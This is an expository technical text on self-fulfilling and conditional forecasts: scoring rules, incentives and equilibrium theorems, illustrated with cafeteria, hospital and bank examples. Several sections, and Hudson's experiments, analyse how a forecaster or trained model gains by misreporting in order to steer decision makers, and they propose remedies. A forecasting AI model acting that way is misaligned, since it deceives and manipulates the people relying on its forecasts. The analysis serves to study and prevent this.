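Conditional forecasts create a new incentive to mislead, which Othman and Sandholm described in 2010. Suppose a cafeteria manager can either open a second till or move the salad bar, and asks a forecaster for the chance of a short queue after each. The true chances are 50% with the till and 25% with the salad bar. The manager takes the action with the higher forecast, and the forecaster is scored by the Brier loss on the forecast for that action.

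| Forecast for the till | Forecast for the salad bar | Manager's choice | Chance of a short queue | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | open the till | 50% | 0.25 |
| 20% | 25% | move the salad bar | 25% | 0.19 |

The forecaster scores better by misreporting the till, because the salad bar's 25% chance of a short queue is easier to predict than the till's 50%. The false forecast is never penalized, since the manager doesn't open the till and can't see what would have happened. A calibration plot of the actions taken would look perfect because the forecast for the salad bar is correct, but the manager gets a short queue half as often as with an honest forecast for the till.

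The same problem can cause deaths in the intensive care example. Hudson points out that the best-scoring pair of forecasts is a 90% risk of death without extra care and a risk above 90% with it. The hospital then withholds extra care, and the expected loss is 0.09. Honest forecasts would lead it to provide the care, which lowers the risk of death to 20% but raises the expected loss to 0.16.

Othman and Sandholm proved that if the decision maker always takes the action with the most attractive forecast, no score that treats all outcomes alike guarantees that this action is the best one.

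Boeken and colleagues prove a broader impossibility theorem that covers other ways of choosing an action. It applies to any score, including the Brier and logarithmic scores, that can give a wrong forecast of an easily predictable outcome a lower expected loss than the correct forecast of a less predictable one. For any such score, there is a decision maker for whom the best-scoring forecast is wrong even about the outcome of the action taken, although the target is forecast-invariant. The proof constructs a decision maker who takes the action with the predictable outcome only after receiving that wrong forecast.

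Such a decision maker can be plausible. Suppose the manager opens the till by default and moves the salad bar only if the forecast is at most 40% for the till and at least 40% for the salad bar. An honest forecaster's expected loss is 0.25. If the forecaster instead publishes 40% for both, the manager moves the salad bar and the expected loss falls to 0.21, even though the forecast for that action is 15 percentage points too high.

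Occasional random choices do not solve the problem by themselves. If the manager ignores the forecasts a third of the time and instead picks between the two actions at random with equal probability, the false forecasts still have a lower expected loss (0.22) than the honest ones (0.24).

Using the estimated divergence as the loss removes the gain from misreporting, because the loss no longer depends on which action is easier to predict. But both rows of the table above now have a loss of zero, since the forecast for the action taken is correct in each, so the forecaster has no incentive either to mislead the manager or to be honest about the till.

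### Random choice with reweighting

Chen, Kash and colleagues proposed in 2011 that the decision maker choose at random, giving every action some probability, and divide the forecaster's loss by the probability of the action taken. Suppose the manager takes the action with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other action 10% of the time. With honest forecasts, the expected reweighted loss is

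0.9 × (till loss / 0.9) + 0.1 × (salad bar loss / 0.1),

which is just the till loss plus the salad bar loss. If the forecaster persuades the manager to prefer the salad bar, the probabilities swap places but still cancel. The forecaster therefore gains nothing from changing the manager's choice and does best by being honest about both actions. The expected total is 0.44 for honest forecasts and 0.53 if the forecaster publishes 20% for the till.

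The manager has to be willing to take every action sometimes, including very bad ones, and Hudson argues that people often cannot commit to this. In the intensive care example, withholding extra care from a random 1% of 1,000 patients would cause about seven additional deaths. A smaller probability reduces the harm but makes training harder. If the manager takes an action 1% of the time, the forecaster gets feedback on it once in a hundred decisions, and the loss is then multiplied by 100. Hudson notes that arbitrarily small probabilities require arbitrarily large amounts of training data.

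The designer also has to know the exact probabilities. A program that chooses at random can record them, but a human manager who sometimes departs from the forecast cannot easily supply them. The designer could estimate them from past choices, but Boeken and colleagues say it is unclear whether an unbiased estimate of the reweighted loss exists.

When the probability of taking each action is unknown, combining random choice with the estimated divergence seems the better option. If every action has a positive probability, the expected divergence is zero exactly when the forecasts for all actions are honest. The designer needs at least two outcomes for each action, but not the probability of taking it.

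### Paying the forecaster by the decision maker's result

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020) instead set the forecaster's reward equal to the decision maker's utility. Suppose the manager cares only about getting a short queue, so the forecaster's loss is 0 for a short queue and 1 for a long one. Honest forecasts lead the manager to open the till, for an expected loss of 0.50. A dishonest forecast about the till leads the manager to move the salad bar, for an expected loss of 0.75. The forecaster therefore has an incentive to help the manager make the better choice.

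This payment gives the forecaster no reason to get the probabilities right. Forecasts of 90% for the till and 10% for the salad bar have the same expected loss as the honest forecasts, because the manager opens the till either way. Boeken and colleagues solve this by adding a small strictly proper score for the action taken. If utility and the added score both range from 0 to 1, the score's weight must be smaller than the gap in expected utility between any two actions. A worse action then can't raise the added score enough to make up for the lost utility.

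The gap here is 0.25, so the designer could add 0.2 times the Brier loss.

| Forecast for the till | Forecast for the salad bar | Manager's choice | Loss from the result | Added Brier term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | open the till | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.550 |
| 90% | 25% | open the till | 0.50 | 0.082 | 0.582 |
| 20% | 25% | move the salad bar | 0.75 | 0.038 | 0.788 |

The forecaster now does strictly best by reporting honestly about the till. It could still publish any number below 50% for the salad bar, because nobody observes the result of moving the salad bar.

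The limit on the weight is cautious, since with these numbers misreporting the till would benefit the forecaster only if the weight were above 4. But the designer doesn't know the true probabilities in advance, so needs a guaranteed minimum gap. Boeken and colleagues suggest such a gap may be plausible for a risky operation or a bold marketing campaign. If two actions are nearly equally good, the permitted weight is close to zero and the forecaster has little reason to be accurate.

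A bigger difficulty is that this payment rewards influence and relies on the designer to define which influence is good. If the formula for utility leaves something out, the forecaster gains by steering people towards actions that score well under it. Hudson also warns that the outcome might change the decision maker's utility function, or their ability to report it. For example, a forecaster paid according to user ratings would gain from anything that raised the ratings, whether or not users were better off.

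### Making two forecasters compete

Hudson's remedy is to score forecasters against each other, which doesn't require a formula for utility. Two forecasters each give a conditional forecast, the decision maker acts, and each forecaster's score is its own loss minus the other's. With more than two forecasters, each one's score is its own loss minus the average loss of the others. The scores always add up to zero, so the competition is *zero-sum*.

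Steering the manager towards a predictable action lowers both forecasters' losses equally, so neither gains an advantage over the other. This is also why the incentive to steer disappeared in the petrol example when the program graded two forecasts on the same outcome.

The decision maker also needs a rule for when the forecasters disagree. In Hudson's main theorem, the decision maker believes the more favourable forecast for each action. Hudson proves that under this rule, in every Nash equilibrium between the forecasters, the decision maker takes the best action and both forecasters are honest about that action.

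The proof starts from the fact that either forecaster can get a score of zero by copying the other. Since the scores add up to zero, both must be zero in any equilibrium. So a set of forecasts cannot be an equilibrium if one forecaster could switch to a different forecast and get a negative score, which is better. In the manager's example, there are two ways for the forecasters to cause the wrong choice:

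- **Both understate the till.** If both publish 20% for it, the manager moves the salad bar and both score zero. But if one switches to 50%, the manager believes that forecast and opens the till. The honest forecaster's expected loss is then 0.25 and the other's is 0.34, for a score of −0.09.
- **Both overstate the salad bar.** If both publish 60% for it, the manager moves the salad bar. But if one switches to 25%, the manager still believes the other's 60% and does the same thing. The honest forecaster's expected loss is then 0.19 and the other's is 0.31, for a score of −0.12.

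In both cases, one forecaster can gain by telling the truth because the decision-maker believes the favourable forecast. An honest forecaster can therefore promote an action that the other understates, and can correct an exaggeration without changing the choice.

A manager may be reluctant to ignore half of the forecasts, though. Hudson proves that with two forecasters, averaging their forecasts also works if the manager's preferences satisfy a standard condition, which they do if the manager maximises expected utility. With three or more, averaging may fail because one honest forecaster may be unable to outweigh the others. Choosing at random which forecaster to believe works for any number of forecasters.

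Hudson also proves that among scores that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum scores can provide this guarantee, so a developer is unlikely to get it by accident.

#### Forecasts for the other actions

The theorem does not guarantee honest forecasts for actions that the decision maker rejects, but competition can limit how wrong those forecasts are. Suppose one forecaster publishes far too low a probability for the salad bar. The other could then publish a figure just above 50%, so that the manager moves the salad bar and the first forecaster's error counts toward its score.

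The Brier score never rewards this here, because a forecast above 50% is at least as far from the true 25% as any forecast that is too low. The logarithmic score rewards it if the first forecaster published less than about 8%.

If the manager randomises, both forecasters have to be honest about every action that has some chance of being taken. Unlike Chen and colleagues' method, this does not require the manager to try every action, so the manager can randomise among just those that would be acceptable if their true chances were known.

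Under another of Hudson's rules, the manager always picks an action on which the forecasters disagree, if there is one. In theory, this makes the forecasters honest about every action. But even a tiny error in either forecast creates a disagreement, and the manager may then take an arbitrarily bad action.

A decision maker can handle a long list of actions by splitting it in half, asking for forecasts for each half and repeating with the better one. Ten comparisons are enough to narrow 1,000 actions down to one, and Hudson proves that this method preserves the incentives. Alternatively, a forecaster could first predict which action the decision maker will choose, and then a single comparison between that action and all the others would be enough.

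#### When the forecasters know different things

The proofs assume that both forecasters know the true probabilities. If one knows less, the other may again gain from steering. Suppose the weaker forecaster publishes 50% for everything, so its expected Brier loss is always 0.25, and the manager averages the forecasts. If the better-informed forecaster is honest, the averages are 50% for the till and 37.5% for the salad bar. The manager opens the till, and both forecasters score zero. If the better-informed forecaster instead publishes 20% for the till, the average for the till falls to 35% and the manager moves the salad bar. Its expected loss is then 0.19, compared with the weaker forecaster's 0.25, so its score is −0.06.

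Two copies of the same model have the same information, and using them takes much less compute than training a second model from scratch. Hudson's experiments used this approach.

#### Hudson's experiments

The experiments used the small simulated world from the previous section, in which training rewarded steering directly. It had eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation, and a randomly initialised neural network set the true probabilities. The simulated decision maker chose actions at random but was more likely to choose those with higher expected utility. Training used the logarithmic score.

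Hudson tested two zero-sum versions of this training. In the exact version, the model competed against a frozen copy of itself that made identical forecasts. In the other version, the model used *dropout*, which switches off random parts of the network, to make two slightly different forecasts that competed against each other.

The first experiment started with untrained models. With plain training, the model learned to steer, as described earlier. Both zero-sum versions were less accurate than plain training for the actions taken, but their accuracy across all eight actions improved throughout training, and the decision maker's utility kept rising. The differences from plain training were statistically significant.

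The second experiment started with a model that had already learned to steer. Hudson compared the two zero-sum versions with a simpler treatment that stopped the gradient from passing through the decision maker's choice. The exact version and the simpler treatment performed about equally well. The dropout version removed the steering faster and more completely and led to higher utility. Its advantage was statistically significant over the simpler treatment but not over the exact version.

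The exact version and the simpler treatment are similar because the part of the gradient that rewards steering depends on the difference between the two forecasters' losses. When the forecasters are identical copies, this difference is zero, so that part disappears, as it does when the designer blocks it.

Hudson speculates that the dropout version does better because, when two forecasts differ, the more accurate one gains if the decision maker takes the action it is more accurate about. In an earlier version of the paper, Hudson suggested instead that it does better because the decision maker tries a wider range of actions during training.

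The results held when Hudson averaged the forecasts, used the Brier score, sampled more than two forecasts, trained the model on past data first, or let the decision maker choose only actions with above-median expected utility. But the results come from one small artificial world, and the steering came from a gradient that a designer could have blocked. Zero-sum scoring would be most valuable in cases Hudson did not test, where steering comes from search or from selection among models and there may be no such gradient to block.

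### Fixed pay with audits

Chan considers forecasters who face an audit and are penalized if it reveals a false forecast. The chance of failing the audit increases with the size of the error, so the expected penalty is a divergence between the forecast and the true probability.

Adding this penalty to a proper score reduces steering but never removes it, because both the penalty and the score's own divergence are tiny for small errors. In the petrol example, a penalty equal to the squared difference from 30% raises the best-scoring forecast from 15% to 25.7%. A penalty five times as large raises it to 28.9%.

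Chan's solution is to give the forecaster the same reward whatever the outcome and rely on the audit alone. The forecaster then gains nothing from a more predictable outcome and minimises the expected penalty by being honest.

Audits could work for human experts, whose documents may reveal what they believed. But the auditor must be able to tell how far a forecast is from the truth, and Chan concedes that a false forecast may look as plausible as a true one. Chan also says it is unclear how to impose an audit penalty on an algorithm. A developer could add the penalty to the training loss, but this would require a good estimate of the correct forecast, and a developer who had one could train the assistant on it directly.

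### Choosing a remedy

The estimated divergence seems the most practical choice for an assistant with many users and frequent, similar outcomes, because it requires no model of what users want and no control over what they do. Conditional forecasts are more useful for a single decision maker with a short list of actions, and zero-sum scoring requires less of the decision maker than the alternatives. If every action is harmless to try, choosing at random has the advantage of also testing the forecasts for actions that look unattractive.

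| Remedy | What the designer needs | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated divergence | At least two independent outcomes for each forecast in the same situation | Noisy estimates; no preference between good and bad self-fulfilling forecasts |
| Conditional forecasts with a plain proper score | A list of actions that captures all of the forecast's influence | The forecaster can gain by misreporting actions that nobody takes |
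| Random choice with reweighting | The exact probability of every action, none of them zero | The decision maker must sometimes take bad actions; feedback on rare actions is noisy |
| Utility plus a small proper score | A formula for utility and a minimum gap between actions | The forecaster exploits errors in the formula; forecasts for untaken actions can be wrong |
| Zero-sum scoring | Two forecasters with the same knowledge | A better-informed forecaster can gain from steering; forecasts for untaken actions can be wrong |
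| Fixed pay with audits | An independent way to find out the correct forecast | No clear way to apply it to an algorithm |

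## When a perfectly accurate forecast is an equilibrium

The designer trains for accuracy as a proxy for equilibrium. Geiger and colleagues prove that a self-fulfilling forecast does lead to an equilibrium, under four assumptions about the users. Their first theorem has two parts:

- If the accuracy loss is zero, the users' behaviour is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium of the game they would play without an assistant.
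- Conversely, if that game has a strict Bayesian Nash equilibrium, the outcome distribution it produces is a self-fulfilling forecast.

Both parts hold for every statistical distance, since all of them are zero in the same case.

### The proof, with an example

In the two-user cafeteria game, each user prefers noon but wants to avoid the other. Suppose user 2 also has a morning meeting that runs over one day in four. Only user 2 knows when this happens, and going at noon on those days has a payoff of −1. The assistant forecasts that user 1 will certainly go at 1pm and that user 2 will go at noon with probability 75%.

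User 1 reads the forecast for user 2 and expects 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 from noon and 1 × 0.75 = 0.75 from 1pm, so user 1 goes at 1pm. User 2 reads that user 1 will be there at 1pm. On an ordinary day, user 2's payoffs are 2 at noon and 0 at 1pm, so user 2 goes at noon. When the meeting overruns, the payoffs are −1 at noon and 0 at 1pm, so user 2 goes at 1pm. User 2 therefore goes at noon on 75% of days, and the forecast is correct.

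These choices are also an equilibrium. User 1 used the forecast to calculate average payoffs of 0.75 for 1pm and 0.5 for noon. Because the forecast is correct, these are the actual average payoffs given what user 2 does, so user 1 cannot gain by switching, and neither can user 2.

The general proof follows the same steps:

1. Each user takes the option with the highest expected payoff according to the forecast.
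2. The loss is zero, so in practically every public situation the forecast equals the outcome distribution, and the expected payoffs are correct.
3. A user's private signal contains no further information about the outcome, so the expected payoffs are also correct given everything the user knows.
4. The user's own choice does not affect the quantity in the forecast. Its distribution therefore depends only on what the others do, and the user's choice is a best response to the others' strategies.

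Conversely, if the assistant publishes the outcome distribution of a strict equilibrium, then by the same reasoning each user's expected payoffs are the same as in that equilibrium. Because the equilibrium is strict, each user's equilibrium choice is the only one with the highest expected payoff. Every user therefore makes that choice, which produces the published distribution.

If the meeting overran on 40% of days, the assistant would have to forecast that user 2 goes at noon with probability 60%. User 1 would then expect a payoff of 0.8 from going at noon and 0.6 from going at 1pm, so user 1 would go at noon and the forecast for user 1 would be wrong. The same strategies would also no longer be an equilibrium.

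### What goes wrong without each assumption

**Users care about other people's choices only through the quantity in the forecast.** Ana and her friend Ben want to eat together, but the assistant forecasts only how many people will come at noon and at 1pm. It correctly forecasts 200 people at each time. Ana goes at noon and Ben at 1pm. Either would have done better by switching, so this is not an equilibrium, even though the forecast was perfectly accurate, because the forecast didn't include when each of them would come. The same problem arises if the assistant publishes an average queue of 25 people and a user with little time needs to know the chance that it will exceed 40.

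**A user's own choice does not change that quantity.** This assumption fails if, for example, a kitchen cooks a hot meal at 2pm only when at least one person orders it in the morning. The assistant forecasts no hot meal, everyone brings a sandwich, and the forecast is correct, but any user could have had a hot meal by ordering one. In the two-user game, the assumption holds because each user looks only at the forecast for the other. In a crowd of 400, it is nearly true because one person changes the share at noon by only a quarter of a percentage point.

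**Private signals add nothing to the public information about that quantity.** If user 1 shares an office with user 2, user 1 can see when the meeting overruns and could go at noon on those days, which would raise user 1's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.25. But a user who takes the forecast at face value still goes at 1pm every day. The forecast remains exactly right given what the assistant knows, even though user 1 could do better. Geiger and colleagues note that the behaviour may still be an equilibrium of a different game, in which players ignore part of what they know. If the private knowledge is something everyone could share, such as the weather outside, the designer can restore the assumption by giving it to the assistant.

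**Users trust the forecast and act on it.** If all 400 customers go at noon out of habit, an assistant can forecast this perfectly, even though any one of them could avoid the queue by coming at 1pm. A low loss is therefore evidence of an equilibrium only if people use the forecast. When only some customers use the app, the proof still applies to them. If the forecast is accurate, none of them can gain by choosing differently, but the other customers may be standing in a queue they could avoid.

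Geiger and colleagues argue that trust is reasonable once the assistant has become accurate, because a user who then departs from the best response to the forecast departs from an equilibrium. Trust is harder to assume when people see several forecasts, as they would if two cafeteria apps gave different ones. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a paper on political prediction markets, concludes that self-fulfilling effects are most likely when no dominant rival signal, such as polls or expert consensus, competes with the market price.

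### Equilibria that a forecast cannot bring about

The two-user game without the meeting has a third equilibrium, in which both users randomise. If user 2 goes at noon with probability p, user 1's expected payoff is 2(1 − p) from noon and p from 1pm. These payoffs are equal when p = 2/3. If both users go at noon with probability 2/3, each expects a payoff of 2/3 from either time, so neither can gain by switching.

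If the assistant publishes 2/3 for both users, each is indifferent between the two times. In Geiger and colleagues' model, users break ties in favour of the earlier slot, so both go at noon and get 0. The forecast implied only a 4/9 chance that both would go at noon.

If they broke ties in favour of 1pm, they would meet then instead. The forecast would come true only if both randomised with probability 2/3, which an indifferent user has no reason to do. The assistant can't fix this by adjusting the forecast, because both users go at noon if it publishes less than 2/3 for both, and at 1pm if it publishes more.

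Ties can also make a forecast wrong when the equilibrium involves no randomisation. Suppose eating at 1pm always has a payoff of 0, and the assistant publishes the non-strict equilibrium in which user 1 eats at noon and user 2 eats at 1pm. User 2 is indifferent between the two slots and chooses the earlier one, so the forecast is wrong. It would have been right if user 2 broke ties in favour of 1pm. A strict equilibrium therefore guarantees a self-fulfilling forecast, but a forecast can sometimes be self-fulfilling without one.

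Small private differences in taste can remove the ties. Suppose the value of noon to each user varies each day by an amount t, which is spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1 and known only to that user. If the forecast says the other user will go at noon with probability p, a user goes at noon when t is above 3p − 2. At p = 65.6%, this threshold is about −0.031, and t exceeds it 65.6% of the time, so the forecast is self-fulfilling. Each user almost always has a clear preference and doesn't randomise, but the other user doesn't know t and so can't predict the choice any better than if it were random.

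According to Geiger and colleagues, John Harsanyi proved in 1973 that when small random disturbances affect the players' payoffs in a finite game, a strict equilibrium exists with probability 1. The second part of Geiger and colleagues' theorem implies that a self-fulfilling forecast then exists too. This result covers small groups whose individual choices the assistant can observe, but a cafeteria usually records only how many people came, and its customers change from day to day.

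### Crowds in which everyone is the same

Grunberg and Modigliani's condition for a correct public prediction was a continuous response function. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain why continuity is enough by plotting the function, with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the resulting outcome on the vertical axis, both between 0 and 1. The curve starts on the left edge, where it cannot be below the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, where it cannot be above it. If the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal, and at that point the outcome equals the forecast. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the argument to forecasts over any finite number of outcomes.

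There can be more than one self-fulfilling forecast even when the outcome depends continuously on the forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues note that there is only one if the strength of the influence is below 1 everywhere. If two forecasts 10 points apart were both self-fulfilling, the probabilities they produced would also be 10 points apart, but an influence below 1 makes that gap smaller than 10 points. In the bank example, each extra point in a forecast near 60% raises the chance of a run by about 1.2 points, which allows the example to have three self-fulfilling forecasts.

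A user's best response to a forecast is discontinuous, because it switches abruptly from one option to another, and identical users all switch at once. Suppose each user chooses between noon and 1pm, and prefers 1pm exactly when the expected share of people coming then is below 50%. If the forecast share is below 50%, everyone comes at 1pm and the true share is 100%. If it is 50% or more, everyone comes at noon and the true share is 0%, so no forecast can be accurate.

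A probabilistic forecast would also be wrong. If the assistant gave equal chances to 0% and 100%, the expected share would be 50%, but everyone would then go at noon and the share at 1pm would certainly be 0%. Boeken and colleagues call a situation in which no forecast can be correct a "prophet's dilemma". Their epidemic example has the same kind of jump at 50%.

The crowd's game has an equilibrium in which half the users go at each time. It is not strict, because every user is indifferent between the two times. The assistant publishes the same forecast to everyone, so identical users who break ties the same way all choose the same time instead of splitting in half.

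### Varied crowds and the second theorem

Suppose instead that users differ in how crowded a cafeteria they will accept at 1pm. Each user has a type i, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and goes at 1pm if i is greater than the forecast share A. A user of type 0.8 goes at 1pm if the forecast is below 80%, and a user of type 0.3 only if it is below 30%. The share of users with a type above A is 1 − A, so the response function is

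f(A) = 1 − A,

and the self-fulfilling forecast is A = 0.5. Users with types above 0.5 go at 1pm and the others at noon. Nobody wants to switch, and only a user of type exactly 0.5 is indifferent.

A less varied crowd can also have a self-fulfilling forecast. If types are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, a forecast of 50% is still self-fulfilling, but the response is five times as steep. A forecast of 49% now leads to a share of 55%, compared with 51% in the more varied crowd. When types are nearly identical, a self-fulfilling forecast still exists, but it is harder for the assistant to learn because a tiny error in the forecast causes a large change in the outcome.

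The crowd can also change from day to day. Suppose each day's types are spread evenly over a range of width 0.5, whose centre is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.45 and 0.55. If users expect a share of 50%, the true share at 1pm is 40% when the centre is lowest and 60% when it is highest, with all values in between equally likely. The assistant can therefore publish an even spread from 40% to 60%. The average of this forecast is 50%, so users expect a 50% share and the forecast is self-fulfilling.

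Geiger and colleagues' second theorem generalises this example. It guarantees a self-fulfilling forecast of the share of users in each slot, for any finite number of slots, under these conditions:

- **Many small users.** The crowd is a continuous range of types, described by a density, so no group of identical users makes up a noticeable share of it. The density changes continuously with the circumstances of the day, and the proof also assumes that those circumstances have a bounded density.
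- **Smooth payoffs.** A user's payoff from a slot depends on the user's type and on the shares, not on who the other people are, and is a polynomial in both.
- **Types that disagree.** The difference in payoff between any two slots contains a power of i multiplied by a nonzero number that does not depend on the shares.

The last condition holds in the example, where a user's payoff from 1pm minus the payoff from noon is i − A, so i is multiplied by 1. It fails if the difference is i × (0.5 − A). Users have to differ in which slot they prefer, but these users differ only in how strongly they dislike a queue. They all prefer 1pm when A is below 0.5 and noon when it is above, so they behave like the identical crowd and no forecast is self-fulfilling.

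The proof looks at the rule that turns each possible forecast into the outcome distribution it produces. A forecast here is a distribution over shares, so there are infinitely many dimensions and Brouwer's theorem does not apply. Geiger and colleagues use an extension, the Leray–Schauder–Tychonoff theorem, which requires the rule to be continuous on a suitable set of forecasts. The distributions over shares form such a set, and most of the proof establishes continuity:

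1. For a given forecast, the difference in expected payoff between two slots is a polynomial in i. The third condition ensures that this polynomial is not zero everywhere, so only finitely many types are indifferent.
2. A small change in the forecast changes the polynomial's coefficients slightly. Only types close to an indifferent one can change their minds.
3. Because the density of types has an upper limit, few users have such types, and the shares change only slightly.

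In the example, raising the forecast from 50% to 51% changes the choices of users with types between 0.50 and 0.51, who make up 1% of the crowd. If every user had type 0.505, the same increase would change everyone's choice.

Together, the two theorems show that the crowd's game has an equilibrium and that an assistant can bring one about by forecasting only totals, which is useful where privacy rules prevent it from recording individual choices. Geiger and colleagues note that earlier proofs that large games have equilibria would not have been enough, partly because those equilibria may not be strict. But the second theorem holds the public information fixed and gives users no private signals beyond their type. Geiger and colleagues consider it less obvious how to drop that restriction. The theorem also does not guarantee that there is only one self-fulfilling forecast or show how to find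 one.

### When the forecast is only nearly accurate

A real assistant will not reach a loss of exactly zero, so the following bound extends the first theorem to small errors. It follows from the same four assumptions but is not a result in Geiger and colleagues' paper.

If each user's payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the total variation between the forecast and the outcome distribution is at most e, then the forecast gives an expected payoff for every option that is within e of the true one. Total variation is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Moving it changes an expected payoff by at most e, because the payoffs from any two outcomes differ by at most 1.

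Let b be the option a user chose and c any other option. Then

true payoff of c ≤ forecast payoff of c + e ≤ forecast payoff of b + e ≤ true payoff of b + 2e.

The middle step holds because the user chose the option with the highest forecast payoff. No user can therefore gain more than 2e by deviating, so their choices form an approximate Nash equilibrium.

The factor of 2 is necessary. Suppose packing a lunch has a payoff of 1 if the queue is long and 0 if it is short, and buying lunch has the opposite payoffs. The forecast chance of a long queue is just under 50%, so the user buys lunch. If the true chance is 60%, buying lunch has an expected payoff of 0.4 and packing one has 0.6. The user loses 0.2 in expected payoff, about twice the forecast's error of about 0.1.

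The bound also holds on average over days. If the accuracy loss L(π) uses total variation, the average gain from any other strategy is at most 2L(π). The assistant with a 20-point error on Mondays and none on Fridays had a loss of 0.1, so its users could gain at most 0.2 on average.

An approximate equilibrium need not resemble an exact one. In the earlier example with an influence of 0.9, the self-fulfilling forecast was 30%, but a forecast of 0% made the true probability 3%. If the users who read the 0% forecast meet the four assumptions, none can gain more than 0.06 by deviating, even though the event is only one-tenth as likely as in the exact equilibrium.

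The bound is useful only if some forecast is nearly accurate. In the two-user game, any forecast that gives both users the same probability of going at noon is wrong by at least a third for each of them. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) avoids this problem by letting players choose near-best replies that change continuously with the forecast. For example, each user's probability of going at noon could fall gradually from 1 to 0 as the forecast for the other user rises from 63.3% to 70%. A forecast of 65.6% is then self-fulfilling, as it was with private differences in taste. At that forecast, going at noon is better by 0.031, so each user loses about 0.011 on average by going at 1pm 34% of the time.

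Foster and Hart prove that if such players' behaviour is close enough to the forecast, nobody can gain much more by changing their behaviour than the small amount they already give up by not replying perfectly. The players' behaviour is their reply to the forecast. Because the reply rule is continuous and the forecast is close to the behaviour, the behaviour is also close to what the rule would give as a reply to that same behaviour.

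### What the bound implies for the choice of distance

When the loss is zero, all distances are equivalent, but above zero they provide different guarantees. Total variation gives the simplest guarantee, 2e, but a designer cannot train on it using single outcomes. The designer can instead train on a proper score and convert its divergence into a bound on total variation.

For the logarithmic score, Pinsker's inequality implies that total variation is at most √(D/2), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so no user can gain more than √(2D) by deviating. If the forecast is 50% and the true probability is 70%, D is 0.082 and the limit on the gain is 0.405, close to the limit of 0.4 calculated directly from total variation.

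Because of the square root, a tight limit on users' gains requires a very small divergence. To ensure that no user can gain more than 0.1, D must be at most 0.005, and for 0.01 it must be at most 0.00005. Once D reaches 0.5, the limit is 1, which is no restriction. *On f-Divergences* (2018) compares Pinsker's inequality with one by Bretagnolle and Huber, which is tighter when D exceeds about 1.594, but neither gives a useful limit on users' gains at divergences that large.

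No similar limit holds in the other direction. *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding* (2012) points out that total variation can be arbitrarily close to zero while the Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite. If the assistant publishes 0% for an event with a true chance of 0.1%, the divergence is infinite, but no user can gain more than 0.002. A high logarithmic loss therefore does not show that users are far from equilibrium.

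Numbers this small can still correspond to a serious mistake, because the payoff scale runs from each user's worst outcome to their best. Suppose some savers' worst outcome is losing all their savings, and they can avoid it by moving the money at a cost of 0.002. If the assistant publishes a 0.1% chance of bank failure and the true chance is 1%, they leave the money where it is. Moving it would have gained them 0.008, which is within the bound of 0.018 but four times the cost of moving. This is another reason to prefer the logarithmic score for rare disasters.

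The Brier score has an equally good guarantee for yes/no outcomes, since its divergence is the square of the total variation. The guarantee weakens when there are many outcomes. Suppose there are 100 possible queue lengths, the true distribution is spread evenly over 50 of them, and the forecast is spread evenly over the other 50. The total variation is 1, its maximum, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite, but the Brier divergence, which is the sum of the squared differences, is only 0.04 out of a possible 2.

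Total variation can be too strict for queue lengths. If the assistant forecasts exactly 25 people and exactly 20 come, the total variation is 1 and the bound gives no guarantee, though most users would hardly mind the error. Let k be the most that one extra person in the queue can change a user's payoff. A forecast error then changes expected payoffs by at most k times the Wasserstein distance, and the same derivation gives a bound of 2k times that distance. Here the distance is 5, so with k = 0.01 the bound is 0.1. The designer can train on the energy score instead, because its divergence for a single quantity is the Cramér distance, which also bounds the Wasserstein distance when the queue has a maximum length.

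| Distance from the forecast to the outcome distribution | Most a user can gain by deviating | When the guarantee is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation, e | 2e | Near misses count as complete errors |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence, D | √(2D) | The forecast gives almost no probability to something that can happen |
| Sum of squared differences over n outcomes, B | √(nB) | There are many possible outcomes |
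| Wasserstein distance, W | 2kW | One extra person can change a payoff sharply |
| Cramér distance, C, for queues of up to M people | 2k√(MC) | As for Wasserstein distance, or when M is large |

To use these limits, the designer has to estimate the distance itself, because the average score also includes the entropy.

The logarithmic score seems the safest choice when the designer knows little about the users, because its guarantee depends neither on the number of outcomes nor on how payoffs vary with them. The energy score is more suitable for a cafeteria where each extra person in the queue adds a little to users' wait. It protects users with a fixed deadline less well. Suppose a student will miss an exam if more than 22 people are waiting, and relies on a forecast of exactly 20. If 25 people are waiting, the student misses the exam even though the forecast was only five too low.

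## Reaching an accurate forecast by repeated retraining

Even when a self-fulfilling forecast exists, the assistant has to find it without knowing the response function. It can only publish a forecast, observe the outcome and adjust. The usual ways of adjusting work well for forecasting the weather but can fail when users' reactions to a forecast change the outcome.

### Why past outcomes can be a poor guide

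Suppose the assistant in the two-user cafeteria game publishes yesterday's choices as today's forecast. On the first day it forecasts that both users will go at noon, so both go at 1pm. On the second day it forecasts 1pm for both, so both go at noon. The users queue together every day and get 0, although either pure equilibrium would give one of them 2 and the other 1. Geiger and colleagues use a similar example to show how a naive assistant causes endless oscillation.

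In this record, both users go at noon on half the days and both go at 1pm on the other half, so a statistician who treated it as independent data would forecast a 50% chance of each. But if the assistant publishes that forecast, each user expects a payoff of 1 from noon and 0.5 from 1pm, so both go at noon and the forecast is wrong again.

More data does not help. As noon days accumulate, their share of the record rises until it passes two thirds. Both users then switch to 1pm, and the share stays close to two thirds. The forecasts look calibrated because the assistant gives noon about a 67% chance and noon happens on about 67% of days. But the users meet every day, and a confident forecast of either pure equilibrium would have been right every time.

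### Moving part of the way towards the outcome

In the varied crowd, where users differ in how much crowding they accept, a forecast that a share A will come at 1pm leads to an actual share of 1 − A. If the assistant starts at 0.3 and repeats each day's outcome, its forecasts alternate between 0.3 and 0.7 forever. If it moves only half-way from its forecast to the outcome, it reaches the self-fulfilling forecast in one step:

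0.3 + 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.5.

Geiger and colleagues' main algorithm, *Expodamp*, applies this idea every day:

new forecast = old forecast + s × (outcome − old forecast).

Here s is the step size, and when s = 1 the new forecast equals yesterday's outcome. Forecasters already used this formula, called exponential smoothing, for quantities that forecasts do not affect.

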